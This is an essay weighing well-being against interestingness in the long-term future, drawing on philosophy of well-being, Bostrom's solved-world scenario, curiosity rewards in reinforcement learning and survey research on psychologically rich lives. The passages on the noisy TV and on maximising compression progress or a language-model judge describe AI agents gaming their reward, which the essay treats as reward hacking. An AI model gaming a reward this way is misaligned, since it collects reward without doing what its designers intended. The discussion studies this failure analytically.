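# Weighing well-being against curiosity and interestingness in the long-term future

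## The choice between a happy world and an interesting one

The trade-off between well-being and interestingness concerns how much comfort and safety, if any, people should give up so that their lives, or the world as a whole, contain more novelty, discovery and challenge. Utopian novelists have written about it for about a century. Philosophers encounter it when they ask what makes a life go well and when they compare whole populations. It has stayed mostly theoretical because no society has been rich enough to offer everyone comfort, but advanced AI could change that.

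### Four worlds

Four imagined worlds make the choice easier to see.

The Pod holds 100,000 people in the deepest meditative bliss anybody can reach. Their average happiness stays extremely high, but nothing else happens that a historian could record.

Pala is the island society in Aldous Huxley's last novel, *Island* (1962). Its few inhabitants are healthy and well educated, and suffering is rare. They also climb rocks as a spiritual exercise, hold psychedelic ceremonies, fall in love, and keep learning and changing.

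Muzak and Potatoes is a world of trillions of people whose lives are all much alike and only just worth living. The name comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit's phrase for a life of piped music and plain food. Parfit used such a world to object to the total view, according to which a world is as good as the sum of the well-being in it. On that view, enough barely good lives would outweigh a small population of excellent ones, an implication he called the Repugnant Conclusion.

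Galactic Westeros is an imagined future in which feuding kingdoms like those in *Game of Thrones* span a galaxy. Trillions of people live among intrigues, wars and love affairs, and some make great art from them. Many others are slaves or otherwise miserable, and average well-being is barely above zero.

| | Low interestingness | High interestingness |
|---|---|---|
| **High average well-being** | The Pod | Pala |
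| **Low average well-being** | Muzak and Potatoes | Galactic Westeros |

Pala is both happy and interesting, so choosing it requires no trade-off. Choosing between the Pod and Galactic Westeros is harder. Some people would rather that Westeros existed, though they might not want to move there, because preferring a world as a spectator is different from preferring it as an inhabitant. Someone in severe pain would presumably choose the Pod without much thought.

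The worlds in the grid also differ in population and inequality. Westeros has at least ten million times as many people as the Pod, and happiness is very unequal there, whereas everyone in Muzak and Potatoes is about equally happy. A person who favours one world over another may be reacting to these differences rather than to how interesting the world is.

### What makes a life go well

Well-being, as philosophers use the word, is how well a life goes for the person living it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* uses the words "good for" to distinguish it from other kinds of value. The serenity of a Vermeer painting, for example, is a kind of goodness, but it is not good for the painting. Theories of well-being usually fall into three families, which imply different things about the Pod.

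Hedonists hold that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences make a life go better or worse. Jeremy Bentham measured experiences by their duration and intensity, and by that measure the Pod is close to ideal. But suppose a soul waiting to be born can choose between eighty years of rich human life and the life of a barely sentient oyster, which is mildly pleasant and lasts as long as the soul likes. If only duration and intensity count, the oyster's life is better once it is long enough. Many people disagree, saying that no length would be enough. John Stuart Mill answered that pleasures also differ in quality, so that reading Shakespeare is better than any amount of animal pleasure, but his critics reply that "quality" introduces something other than pleasantness. A hedonist who wants to rate the Pod lower because it is dull needs an argument like Mill's, and it is not obvious that the resulting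 view is still hedonism.

Robert Nozick's experience machine is a further objection to hedonism. The machine gives its user any experience she likes, such as writing a great novel, and she never knows that she is plugged in. Nozick thought that plugging in would be a big mistake, because people want to do things and not only to feel as if they had done them. Hedonists reply that people who care about activities for their own sake tend to get more pleasure than people who chase pleasure directly, so pleasure may explain the intuition against the machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the machine alone.

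Desire theorists hold that a life goes well to the extent that the person gets what she wants. On this view, a dull life harms only people who want something else, and the meditators in the Pod apparently do not. But the meditators may be like an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to become a cook or a gardener, and he stays because he has no conception of either life. Some desire theorists therefore look to what a person would want if she knew all the relevant facts. This version of the theory has to deal with a case made famous by John Rawls, in which a brilliant Harvard mathematician knows her options and wants, above all, to count blades of grass. If she is informed and not neurotic, these theorists have to accept that counting grass is the best life for her.

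Objective list theorists say that some things other than pleasure and satisfied desire are good for people, commonly including knowledge and friendship. The Pod does badly on this view because nobody in it finds anything out. Critics call such lists élitist because they credit people with benefits that those people may neither enjoy nor want. A hybrid theory softens this objection by counting the listed goods only when the person enjoys or wants them. This change does little to help the Pod, because its inhabitants make no discoveries to enjoy.

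### Novelty, curiosity and interest

Curiosity, novelty and interestingness overlap in everyday speech but need to be distinguished here. Curiosity is a mind's wish to find things out for their own sake. Novelty is difference from what one has met before, whether or not one can learn from it. Interestingness is the quality of holding a mind's attention with something new that it can learn or follow.

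Novelty alone doesn't make something interesting. Every frame of television static is new, but nobody watches it for long. The game designer Raph Koster says that players get bored once they have grasped a pattern, and get frustrated and quit when they find only noise. What interests them lies somewhere in between, and changes as they learn. *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, by the computer scientists Herrmann and Schmidhuber, treats something as interesting to the extent that it promises further learning.

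In *The Interesting and the Pleasant*, the philosopher Lorraine Besser (2023) argues that being interesting is a property of experiences rather than things. Her example is a biography of Jack Kerouac. Ingrid, who had a sheltered upbringing, is enthralled by it and plans to read every other biography of him. Anna has to force herself to finish it and remembers only that he abandoned his daughter. Their experiences differ because they bring different values and expectations to the book. On this account, novelty can make an experience interesting, and so can a false expectation. Being interested in something does not guarantee an interesting experience, since a student may be very interested in reading Kant and then find the reading dull.

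People also call whole lives and whole worlds interesting. Besser believes that interest requires somebody to experience it, which raises the question of who finds Galactic Westeros interesting. Its courtiers and generals may, but a slave there may find it mostly frightening and monotonous. Much of its appeal seems to be to a reader looking in from outside.

### Three roles that interest can play

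Interestingness might matter as a means to well-being, as money does. The Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) uses wealth as its standard example of something valuable only for what it brings. Hedonists have to treat interest the same way. On their view, an absorbing book is good for its reader because, and as long as, she enjoys it.

Interest might instead be part of well-being, so that an interesting life is better for the person living it even if it is no more pleasant. Besser takes this view, arguing that the interesting works much as the pleasant does. People recognise its value from the inside when they experience it, and the fact that an activity is interesting already gives them some reason to take it up. The philosopher Willem van der Deijl similarly counts novelty of experience among the features that matter to well-being beyond pleasure. *Do All Interesting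 Experiences Add to the Quality of Life?*, a reply to Besser's work, reports her view that interested engagement can be good for a patient with Alzheimer's disease even when it brings no pleasure and reflects no agency. Besser also accepts that if someone finds the gory details of Charles Manson's crimes interesting, the experience has some value for that person, though moral values or other parts of the person's own good can outweigh it.

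Interestingness might also be good apart from anyone's well-being. A stock philosophical example of this kind of value is a universe that contains a single beautiful Vermeer and nobody to look at it. Anyone who thinks this universe is better than an empty one rejects welfarism, the view that well-being is the only value. Someone could likewise think that a strange and intricate universe is better than an empty one, even with nobody there to observe it. According to Arena Magazine's *A Solved World*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the idea that people could make it their purpose to increase the amount of interestingness in the universe. That purpose is consistent with valuing interestingness for its own sake, but a person could also pursue it for the sake of the minds who would enjoy the result.

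The trade-off between well-being and curiosity depends heavily on the role curiosity plays. For example, a town might have enough money to run a telescope or heat its public baths, but not both. If it runs the telescope, the astronomers will be cold and often frustrated, while if it heats the baths, the bathers will be content.

Suppose a town must choose between keeping its observatory open and funding public baths. If interestingness matters only as a means to well-being, the observatory's value depends on how much it improves people's lives, including through useful discoveries. The town should close it if the baths would do more for people, or if a harmless pill could put the astronomers in the same good mood.

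If interest is part of well-being, no such pill is a full replacement. The astronomers' absorbed nights, including the miserable ones, count in their own right, and the town weighs them against the bathers' comfort. A perfect simulation of the night sky might be as good as the real one, at least for someone who values interest purely as an experience. Once the last astronomer retires and nobody looks at the data, there is no interest left to weigh against the bathers' comfort.

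If interestingness is good apart from anyone's well-being, the catalogue of odd stars improves the world even if it never benefits anyone. The town could then have reason to leave the baths cold even though everybody, including the astronomers, would be better off warm. Only on this view can a choice be right when it leaves everyone affected worse off. That is a lot to accept, and a person can think the Pod dreary without accepting it, since an objective list theorist can already object that the Pod is bad for the people inside.

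### Why advanced AI sharpens the question

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely, govern it well and make good use of it. Technological maturity is the condition in which nearly every physically possible capability has been developed. In what Bostrom calls a solved world, which is technologically mature and well governed, nothing practical depends on human effort any more. Most earlier utopias were shallower because they still had scarcity and sickness and only handled them better, as the blog Astral Codex Ten explains in its *Book Review* of *Deep Utopia*.

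Scarcity currently largely determines how much comfort and challenge people have. A farmer with a harvest to bring in has to exert herself, take risks and solve a few problems, whether she wants to or not. In an interview for Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), Bostrom compares such necessities, including earning the rent, to an insect's exoskeleton, which holds the soft parts together and gives them a shape. Without these necessities, people would have to structure their lives themselves. He suggests golf as a small model. The aim is to get a ball into eighteen holes, but the player agrees not to carry it there by hand, because the point is to have something to do. In a solved world, people would have to adopt many such rules deliberately and decide how strict to make them.

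One obvious objection is that people are already much richer than their ancestors and still have things they need to do. Nearly a century ago, John Maynard Keynes expected that people four to eight times richer would hardly work. By Bostrom's rough estimate, people now work perhaps 25% less than they did then, and they have spent much of the extra wealth on goods meant to outdo the neighbours. Bostrom replies that unsatisfied wants do not by themselves create a need for human work. If two billionaires both want the longest yacht in the world, at least one will always be disappointed, but if AI systems build yachts better and more cheaply than people do, neither man gets closer to having it by building one himself. This reply seems right if AI systems are better than people at almost everything, but that is an assumption of the thought experiment, and Bostrom himself expects some exceptions.

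Losing jobs would be the smaller part of the change. Work has long been a way for people to realise themselves, as Agatonović (2025) points out, but a society could perhaps replace it with hobbies, sport, art and conversation. In a review of *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) describes Bostrom's distinction between this "shallow redundancy" and deep redundancy, in which effort is pointless even for self-improvement. For example, tiny machines could exercise people's bodies while they sleep, and AI could edit their brains to give them knowledge without study.

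Deep redundancy especially weakens the case for valuing interest as a means to other goods. Curiosity has been valuable partly because it leads to useful discoveries, but in a solved world machines would make those discoveries. Interesting activities also cheer people up, but Bostrom thinks that drugs or direct manipulation of the brain could provide far more pleasure than anyone now experiences. Someone who wants a solved world to be interesting therefore has to argue mainly that interest is itself part of a good life, or that it is worth having for some reason beyond anyone's life. Hammerton complains that the book suggests rich experience might make up for lost meaning but never defends an account of how to weigh such goods against each other, and without one it is hard to say whether the exchange is worth making.

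Technological maturity would also let people change human nature. Arena Magazine objects to Bostrom's picture on this point, arguing that people who lived to see such a world would want to change, and that its inhabitants would mostly be new kinds of beings. If so, the choice is about which kinds of minds should exist as well as what to give them. A society could make life varied enough to hold its members' attention, or it could alter them to need very little variety, which at its extreme would roughly be the Pod.

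Some of these decisions would come well before a solved world. In an AI-mediated civilisation, where AI systems do most of the research, production and administration and shape what people see and can do, whoever configures those systems already decides how much difficulty and surprise everyone else encounters.

### Where well-being and interest conflict

Within one life, comfort competes with novelty. Besser (2020), writing with the psychologist Shigehiro Oishi, describes a woman called Natalya who would always choose the unexpected over the safe and secure. As a result, she has stayed in many seedy motels, and she does not always enjoy them. If she travels alone, the conflict is easy to live with, because the person who bears the discomfort also gets the experience, and she can stop. But Natalya brings her family, who are unhappy about it.

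A harder conflict arises when some people's misery makes the world as a whole more interesting. Galactic Westeros is an extreme case, because its slaves help to create the drama and may get nothing from it. In milder and more familiar cases, readers admire a great novel about trench warfare without ever having been in a trench, and diners enjoy varied cuisines that depend on animals in factory farms. Natalya can weigh her own bad nights against her own good stories, but nobody in Westeros is in a position to do that on a slave's behalf, and the slave did not agree to the arrangement. If interestingness is only a part of well-being, the slave's loss has to be weighed against gains to actual people. But if it is good apart from anyone's well-being, a more interesting world could in principle justify his suffering, which many will take as a reason to reject the view or to put strict limits on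 it.

Survival can also conflict with discovery. *Nick Bostrom an introduction* summarises Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis as the claim that innovation proceeds largely by trial and error and creates increasingly catastrophic risks as technology grows more powerful. A civilisation that stopped exploring might be safer but duller, while one that continued would accept some risk each year of a catastrophe from which it could not recover. The people who lost most would be those who never got to live. But extinction would end discovery as well as comfort, so even someone who cares only about how much a civilisation eventually finds out has a reason to slow down when the next experiment might be its last.

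## How interestingness is defined and measured

In the 1960s and early 1970s, the psychologist Daniel Berlyne found that people's interest in patterns and sounds tends to rise with complexity up to a point and then fall. *god mode is boring musings on interestingness* gives the examples of a nursery rhyme, which is too simple to be interesting, and the noise of a dial-up modem, which is too complex. Something similar may hold for other animals. The *‘novelty U-curve’ directory* on gwern.net lists a 2022 study reporting that macaques pay more attention to moderately surprising information.

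Berlyne's curve does not specify where the peak lies. The same chess problem can bore a grandmaster and baffle a beginner, so its complexity alone cannot determine how interesting it is. Since about 1990, computer scientists have tried to define interest with a formula, mostly to build machines that explore. They usually work with reinforcement learning, in which a program called an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring it a numerical reward. Such rewards can be very rare. In a maze, for example, the agent might get one point at the exit and nothing before it, so it gets no feedback on its progress along the way. Researchers therefore add a curiosity reward, which the agent computes from its own observations. This reward should be high when the agent encounters something interesting.

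### From prediction error to compression progress

The simplest curiosity reward is prediction error. The agent has a model that predicts what it will observe next, and the reward is the size of the model's mistake. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, recalls that his first version, from 1990, optimistically assumed that a predictor would improve wherever its errors were high. That assumption is often wrong, and *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the example of an agent watching leaves move in a breeze. The agent cannot predict every flutter, so its error stays high and it keeps watching, even though the leaves don't affect anything it does.

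Bayesian surprise measures how much an observation changes the observer's beliefs. Suppose a woman has a coin that is either fair or two-headed, and she gives each possibility a probability of one half. After a toss, she multiplies each possibility's new probability by the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one, and then adds up the results. If the coin lands tails, she becomes certain that it is fair, and the sum is 1 × log₂(1 ÷ ½), or 1 bit. If it lands heads, the probability that it is two-headed rises only to two-thirds, and the sum is about 0.08 bits. Once she knows that the coin is fair, further tosses have no Bayesian surprise, but prediction error would stay high because she still can't predict any of them.

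Schmidhuber dates the use of this divergence as a curiosity reward to 1995. He reports that Baldi and Itti, who named it Bayesian surprise in 2005, used it to explain some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches had. *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise* (2024) applies a related reward to simulated agents in T-shaped mazes, on the hypothesis that noise will distract them less than it distracts agents that pursue prediction error. Bayesian surprise is limited because an observer can only update beliefs about possibilities she has considered. For example, the digits of π look random to anyone who checks only for statistical regularities, even though a very short program produces all of them.

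Learning progress is how much an agent's predictions improve. In the simplest version, the agent makes a prediction, trains its model on what it then observes, and checks how much smaller the error has become. Watching leaves in a breeze should produce little learning progress on average, because it hardly improves the model.

Compression progress expresses the same idea in bits. An observer who finds a pattern in her past observations can describe them more briefly, and her reward is the number of bits this saves. Schmidhuber's main example is Newton's law of gravity, which takes only a few symbols to write down but shortens the description of every recorded fall of an apple. Einstein's general relativity brought further progress by accounting for deviations from Newton's predictions.

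Three streams of 1,000 bits show how the measures differ. One is constant, one is random noise, and one looks random but contains a pattern that the observer can learn.

| Stream | Bits needed before learning | Bits needed after learning | Compression progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Random noise | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Hidden pattern | 1,000 | 300 | 700 |

Only the hidden pattern earns a reward for compression progress, but prediction error ranks the streams differently. If surprise is also measured in bits, the observer's total surprise at a stream equals the length of her description of it. Before learning, the totals for the noise and the hidden pattern are therefore both 1,000 bits. After learning, the pattern's total falls to 300 while the noise's stays at 1,000, so an agent that seeks prediction error will then prefer the noise.

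The 300 bits have to include the bits needed to state the pattern itself. Otherwise an observer could memorise the noise, count her memory of it as a pattern, and claim to have saved 1,000 bits.

The reward also stops once there is nothing left to learn. Someone who looks at the patterned stream again needs 300 bits to encode it both before and after, so they get no further reward. Schmidhuber identifies beauty with compressibility and interestingness with the rate at which compressibility improves, so a face can bore people who still find it beautiful. His account also offers an explanation of Berlyne's curve. People learn little from a song they have just heard ten times or from one whose rhythm and tonality are completely foreign to them, and they learn more from songs in between. He rejects earlier theories that looked for an ideal ratio of the expected to the unexpected, because the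 best mixture depends on what the listener already knows.

In 2008 the evidence that human interest works this way was mostly anecdotal. Schmidhuber learned to juggle as an adult and noticed in the mirror that he grinned whenever he improved. He proposed experiments to test whether people feel most rewarded when their predictions are improving fastest. There is also no general way to find the shortest description of a set of data, so any practical version of the measure depends on the compression method chosen.

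### The noisy TV

An agent rewarded for prediction error can stay in front of a screen of static because it can never predict the next image. Researchers call this weakness the noisy TV problem. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested it with such a screen in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*.

Burda and colleagues first trained agents in 54 simulated environments, most of them Atari games, using only prediction error as the reward and not the game score. The agents often played well anyway. With one way of encoding the images, they scored more points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games, and an agent playing *Super Mario Bros.* discovered 11 levels. Agents also learned to avoid dying, because death returned them to the start of the game, which they could already predict. Burda and colleagues suggest that seeking novelty often earns points because designers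 arrange game worlds to guide players through them. In a few games, however, the curious agents did worse than random ones.

The researchers used a maze of nine rooms, where an agent received one point for reaching the goal in the room furthest from its start. Agents never found the goal without a curiosity reward, but typically learned to reach it every time with one. The researchers then added a TV and gave the agent an action that switched the TV to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still reached the goal consistently if the experiment ran long enough. Because the next channel was unpredictable, agents could now earn the curiosity reward by changing channels, without learning anything about the maze.

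Some ways of measuring novelty avoid this problem but create another. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) treats TV-watching as a case of reward hacking, in which an agent collects reward without doing what its designers wanted. It describes a novelty measure under which an agent would not be distracted by a TV flipping among a few preset images, but could watch forever if the TV kept showing new ones. Each image would be new, but it might teach the agent nothing it could use elsewhere.

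### Newer measures of learning

According to *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021), the first proposed remedy for the noisy TV was to reward only errors that shrink over time. This is hard in practice because an agent sees one noisy example at a time and cannot easily tell improvement from luck.

Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, address this with an extra neural network. The agent's main model predicts what it will observe next. The extra network estimates how large the main model's error would have been, on average, before its latest update, and the reward is this estimate minus the current error. They tested the method on noisy versions of a handwritten-digit task, a 3D maze and Atari games, and report that agents explored more of the maze and earned higher Atari scores than agents using the leading alternatives. They also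 prove that, under simplifying assumptions about the noise, the reward is at least a fixed multiple of the information gained and is zero when the agent learns nothing. The proof guarantees a large reward for learning a lot but does not rule out a large reward for learning a little, so it is weaker than the paper's description of the reward as a "monotone indicator" of information gain suggests.

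*Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) bases its reward on the part of the prediction error that learning can remove. The reward is the current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain at the end of training. A second network, the critic, makes this estimate by learning how hard each place is to predict, which is easier than learning what will appear there.

They tested this in a grid of 900 cells, each showing an image of 200 black or white pixels. In one half of the grid, each cell kept the same image, while in the other half, every visit produced a new random image. An agent started at the edge of the random half and took 35,000 steps, after which the researchers measured how well its model predicted the images in the fixed half. The table gives averages over five runs, and lower numbers are better.

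| Curiosity reward | Final error in the learnable half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Preference for rarely visited cells | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Error above the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise level, supplied by the researchers | 1.74 |

Guessing one half for every pixel would give an error of about 7.07, so the agent that pursued prediction error learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. The agent that pursued one-step learning progress did much better, but still worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to its reliance on a single noisy sample. The critic's estimate for the random cells came within 5% of the true noise level after about 400 steps. The agent using the critic spent 71% of the last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, compared with 43% for random movement.

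Random movement had an advantage because the grid has no internal walls, so a wandering agent will drift into the learnable half. The researchers have not yet tested the method in more complicated environments. The result supports learning as a better target than error, but it also shows that a sensible definition can perform badly when it is estimated poorly.

### Whether people fall for it too

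People seem to be vulnerable to something like the noisy TV. Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, analysed how 57 people moved through a network of images by choosing among three buttons. They had to find a prize five times, and they knew there were prizes of 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs. One region of the network contained 50 images, and most actions there led to another of the 50 at random. The network was designed so that each person would almost certainly keep finding the same prize, but its value differed from person to person.

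People who had found the 2-franc prize kept returning to the random region, and their searches got no shorter between the second round and the fifth. They had reason to keep searching because better prizes existed, but the random region did not lead to any. Some people who had already found the 4-franc prize went there as well. Ignorance of the layout probably does not explain this, since 30 of the 57 could later reconstruct the whole path from the network's dead ends to the last image before the prize. A simulated agent that sought novelty matched people's behaviour better than agents that sought surprise or information gain.

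This seems to conflict with a 2021 neuroscience study that Hou and colleagues cite as the inspiration for their method. The study found that people monitor their own learning progress while exploring. Both findings could be right. *Novelty is not surprise* points out that what people seek depends on their goal. Someone looking for a hidden prize has reason to try unfamiliar places, whereas someone asked to draw an accurate map would do better to look for whatever she is unsure of.

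The experiment gives a reason not to measure interestingness by how much time people spend on something. Modirshanechi and colleagues suggest that the same tendency may help explain social media overuse, in which people continue to explore despite diminishing returns. A feed can hold people's attention with novelty even when it offers them almost nothing to learn.

### Novelty search and language models as judges

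In novelty search, a program records what its earlier attempts did, describes each new attempt by a few features, and scores it by its distance from the most similar earlier one, without predicting anything. For example, a robot trying to get out of a maze may get stuck if it is rewarded for moving closer to the exit, because it may enter a dead end that only a wall separates from the exit. Novelty search rewards it for reaching any place that earlier attempts did not reach, which may eventually include the way around the wall. Stanley and Lehman, who developed this approach, argue that the stepping stones to a good solution often look nothing like the solution, as Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*.

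The result depends on which features the program compares. If it compares pixels, any two screens of static count as very different, so the noisy TV problem returns. The designer has to decide in advance which differences matter, and that decision covers most of what "interesting" was supposed to mean.

*OMNI* (2023) uses a language model to judge which tasks are interesting. The reasoning is that a model trained on vast amounts of human writing has learned much of what people find worthwhile, even though nobody can define it. The model's judgement steers an agent towards tasks that are both interesting and learnable. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) also uses models to generate new tasks as computer code. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and judges whether it is interestingly different, much as a researcher searches the literature before publishing an idea.

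A judge of this kind can rate static as uninteresting immediately, without first learning that static is unpredictable. But its ratings reflect what people have tended to call interesting and don't measure whether anyone learns. It may underrate things that people would find absorbing but have never written about, and overrate familiar subjects because people have written about them so often.

### Open-endedness

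Hughes and colleagues define open-endedness, a related property of a whole process. A system is open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable to some observer. In their example, the system is a research laboratory and the observer is a student elsewhere who reads its papers.

Suppose the student has read the first *t* papers and tries to predict a later one, paper *T*. Let *L*(*t*, *T*) be her expected error. The definition has two conditions:

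- The papers are novel if there is always a harder one to come. For any *t* and any later *T*, some paper *T′* after *T* has *L*(*t*, *T′*) > *L*(*t*, *T*).
- The papers are learnable if reading more of them always helps. Whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*, *L*(*t′*, *T*) < *L*(*t*, *T*).

A student who knew only Newton's mechanics would find Maxwell's equations hard to predict and quantum mechanics harder still, but reading the earlier work would help her with the later work. A TV showing static fails the novelty condition, because she soon learns that every pixel is random, and what follows is no less predictable. A TV that switches between arbitrary, unrelated kinds of noise can keep surprising her, but it fails the learnability condition, because watching the old channels doesn't help her predict the next one.

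The definition includes interestingness indirectly, through the choice of what counts as an error. The student cares about a paper's method but not its font, so a mistake about the font does not count. Hughes and colleagues also give a version measured in bits. In this version, later papers take more bits to describe if the student's reading stays the same, and any given paper takes fewer bits as she reads more. They conjecture that the two versions are equivalent under suitable conditions, but do not prove it.

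Taken literally, the learnability condition is very strict. A single confusing paper that temporarily set the student back would violate it, so the researchers suggest a weaker condition that only requires setbacks to be unlikely. Real systems also tend to meet the definition only for a limited time. AdA, an agent trained on tasks drawn from 25 billion variants, shows little that is new after about a month. Someone who reads harder and harder Wikipedia articles may eventually reach the limits of her memory. If she forgets what a derivative is, more reading no longer prepares her for the chain rule.

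### Judging a civilisation by these measures

Applying these measures to a civilisation first requires choosing an observer. To a human historian, the Pod is close to the constant stream, because after describing one afternoon there she has little left to learn. Galactic Westeros is more like the hidden pattern. But a mind that had already studied a million feuding galaxies might find another as monotonous as the historian finds the Pod. A meditator in the Pod may also notice changes in her own experience that the historian cannot detect.

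The table of three streams is a numerical example of the same point. The patterned stream yields a gain of 700 bits only for someone who does not yet know the pattern but can find it. An expert who already knows it needs 300 bits before and after, and a beginner who can't find it needs 1,000 both times, so neither gains anything. Hughes and colleagues illustrate this with a system that designs aircraft. A mouse cannot understand the designs and an alien superintelligence finds nothing new in them, but a student of aerospace engineering can keep learning from them.

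This matters for an AI-mediated civilisation because its AI systems may make discoveries that people cannot follow. An average Go player eventually stops learning from a superhuman Go program because its style becomes too strange for her to use in her own games. Hughes and colleagues expect superhuman AI to interest people only as far as people can learn to understand it. A civilisation could therefore be fascinating to its AI systems but seem like noise to the people living in it. The researchers give priority to human observers, partly for safety, but this is a choice about whose interest should count. The mathematics works equally well with any other observer. They also suggest that all sufficiently ideal reasoners might eventually agree about which systems are open-ended, but this would not settle which systems are open-ended to people, who have limited memory and time.

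Another problem is that someone who forgets the hidden pattern can discover it again next year and save another 700 bits. If a civilisation's score is the sum of what its members learn, it could raise the score by making them forget and relearn what is already in the library. Counting only what is new to the library would prevent this, but then a child who learns about gravity for the first time would add nothing to the score. The choice between these measures also affects how soon a mature civilisation would run out of novelty.

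None of these measures shows whether anyone benefits. Schmidhuber explicitly excludes the pleasure of a hot bath on a cold day because it does not come from learning. The 700 bits might be saved on birdsong, or on the records of an epidemic in which the pattern is how the disease kills people. The observer might be a program that experiences nothing, in which case the saving would have no value on Besser's view that interest requires somebody to experience it. Bits do not reflect importance either, since saving 700 bits on wallpaper counts as much as saving 700 bits on the laws of heredity. Compression progress could help to estimate how much a given observer could learn in a world, but judging how good that world is requires a separate account of whose lives it improves.

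A measure can also stop tracking what people meant by interestingness once somebody tries to maximise it. Prediction error was a reasonable guide in most of the Atari games but a bad one once the agent had a remote control. Compression progress should avoid the noisy TV problem, but an agent that controls its surroundings could fill them with trivial puzzles, each generated by a simple rule it has not met before, and gain its 700 bits each time. A civilisation that converted its observatories to produce such puzzles might score very well, but few people would call it curious. A language model used as a judge could be exploited in a similar way, because a system trained on its scores might learn to produce things that merely look interesting. Elon Musk's proposal to make AI safe by making it curious has the same problem, since somebody has to specify what the AI's curiosity rewards.

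These failures are less of a problem when a measure is only one piece of evidence. A government could track how much its citizens learn each year and compare the figure with what they say about their lives. The risk would grow if the government funded schools and laboratories according to that figure, because they would then have a reason to raise it in whatever way was easiest.

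## What novelty and curiosity do for people's well-being

A person can learn a great deal without becoming better off. Psychologists have mostly studied whether interesting lives are good for people by asking people about their lives. Much of the recent work concerns psychologically rich lives, which have varied, interesting experiences that change how a person sees the world. Oishi and Westgate (2022), in *A psychologically rich life*, argue that such a life differs from both a happy life and a meaningful one. In this research, a happy life is one of comfort, enjoyment and stability, and a meaningful life is one of purpose and fulfilment.

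### How richness goes with happiness and meaning

*The Psychologically Rich Life Questionnaire* (Oishi, Choi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the usual measure of psychological richness. People rate their agreement with 17 statements, such as "My life has been full of unique, unusual experiences", on a scale from 1 to 7. Agreeing with another statement, "I often feel bored with my life", lowers the score.

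The researchers gave the questionnaire to 203 American students, 369 American online workers, 1,562 American adults and 553 online workers in India. The table shows how richness correlated with other answers in the two largest samples. A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together perfectly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation of richness with | US adults | Indian online workers |
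|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 0.48 | 0.45 |
| Meaning in life | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Positive mood | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Negative mood | −0.28 | −0.30 |
| Social class | 0.22 | 0.20 |

People with richer lives therefore tend to be happier. But a correlation of 0.48 means that differences in richness account for only about 23% of the differences in life satisfaction. The researchers drew the American sample to match the national population, but 71% of those who passed the attention checks were women.

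Part of the correlation may arise because people in a good mood may rate everything about their lives highly. As a partial check in the student study, Oishi and colleagues also asked people who knew the students well to rate them. Students' own richness scores correlated at 0.35 with these outside ratings of their richness but only at 0.22 with outside ratings of their life satisfaction. Some of that drop is expected because friends are imperfect judges of each other's lives, but the link between a rich life and a satisfying one does look weaker when two different people do the rating.

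Even a true correlation would not show that interesting experiences make people happy. Happy people may be more willing to try things, and outgoing people may have both more friends and more interesting experiences. Extraversion correlated with richness at 0.50 among the American adults, and it also predicts happiness. Students who spent a semester abroad provide better causal evidence, but about richness. Before leaving, they rated their lives about as rich as did students who wanted to go but could not. Afterwards, the travellers' ratings had risen a good deal, while the others' had barely changed. Living abroad is therefore fairly likely to add richness, but this comparison does not show whether the travellers were also happier. The evidence on moving house is weaker. Online workers who had moved more often as children reported slightly richer lives (a correlation of 0.13), but the link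 was absent in the two larger samples.

### Which life people would choose

Oishi's team also asked 3,728 people in nine countries to pick the life they would ideally lead. The countries were the United States, Japan, Korea, India, Norway, Singapore, Portugal, Germany and Angola.

| Ideal life | Lowest share in any country | Highest share in any country |
|---|---|---|
| Happy | 49.7% | 69.9% |
| Meaningful | 14.2% (Korea) | 38.5% (Singapore) |
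| Psychologically rich | 6.7% (Singapore) | 16.8% (Germany) |

The happy life came first everywhere, and the meaningful life usually came second. Korea seems to be an exception, since 14.2% chose meaning and at most 69.9% chose happiness, so at least about 16% must have chosen richness. *Beyond pleasurable and meaningful*, a paper on entertainment, reports that participants in the nine countries also rated their actual lives lower on richness than on happiness or meaning.

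The researchers then asked less directly. They had 1,611 Americans say what they most regretted and whether undoing it would have made their lives happier, more meaningful or psychologically richer. About 28% chose psychologically richer. Scientific American gives the example of someone who regretted not going to a four-year college. Among 680 Koreans the figure was about 35%, roughly twice the share of Koreans who had picked a psychologically rich life as their ideal.

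These answers are weak evidence that people want interesting lives more than they admit. There were only three possible answers, so people answering at random would have chosen richness a third of the time. Oishi himself, in The Psychologist (2025), describes the answers as splitting roughly into thirds, which would also happen if many people had no clear view. Regrets are also about lives people never lived, so someone who imagines the college she missed may picture the new friends and ideas but not the debt.

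The forced choice has a different weakness. Todd Kashdan, a psychologist who has spent his career studying curiosity, writes in *Psychological Richness* that people who described their ideal lives in their own words mentioned family, work, money, stability and peace. Kashdan, who says he wanted the theory to be right, reports that richness mostly appeared once researchers gave people a checklist that included it.

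### Newer studies and criticisms

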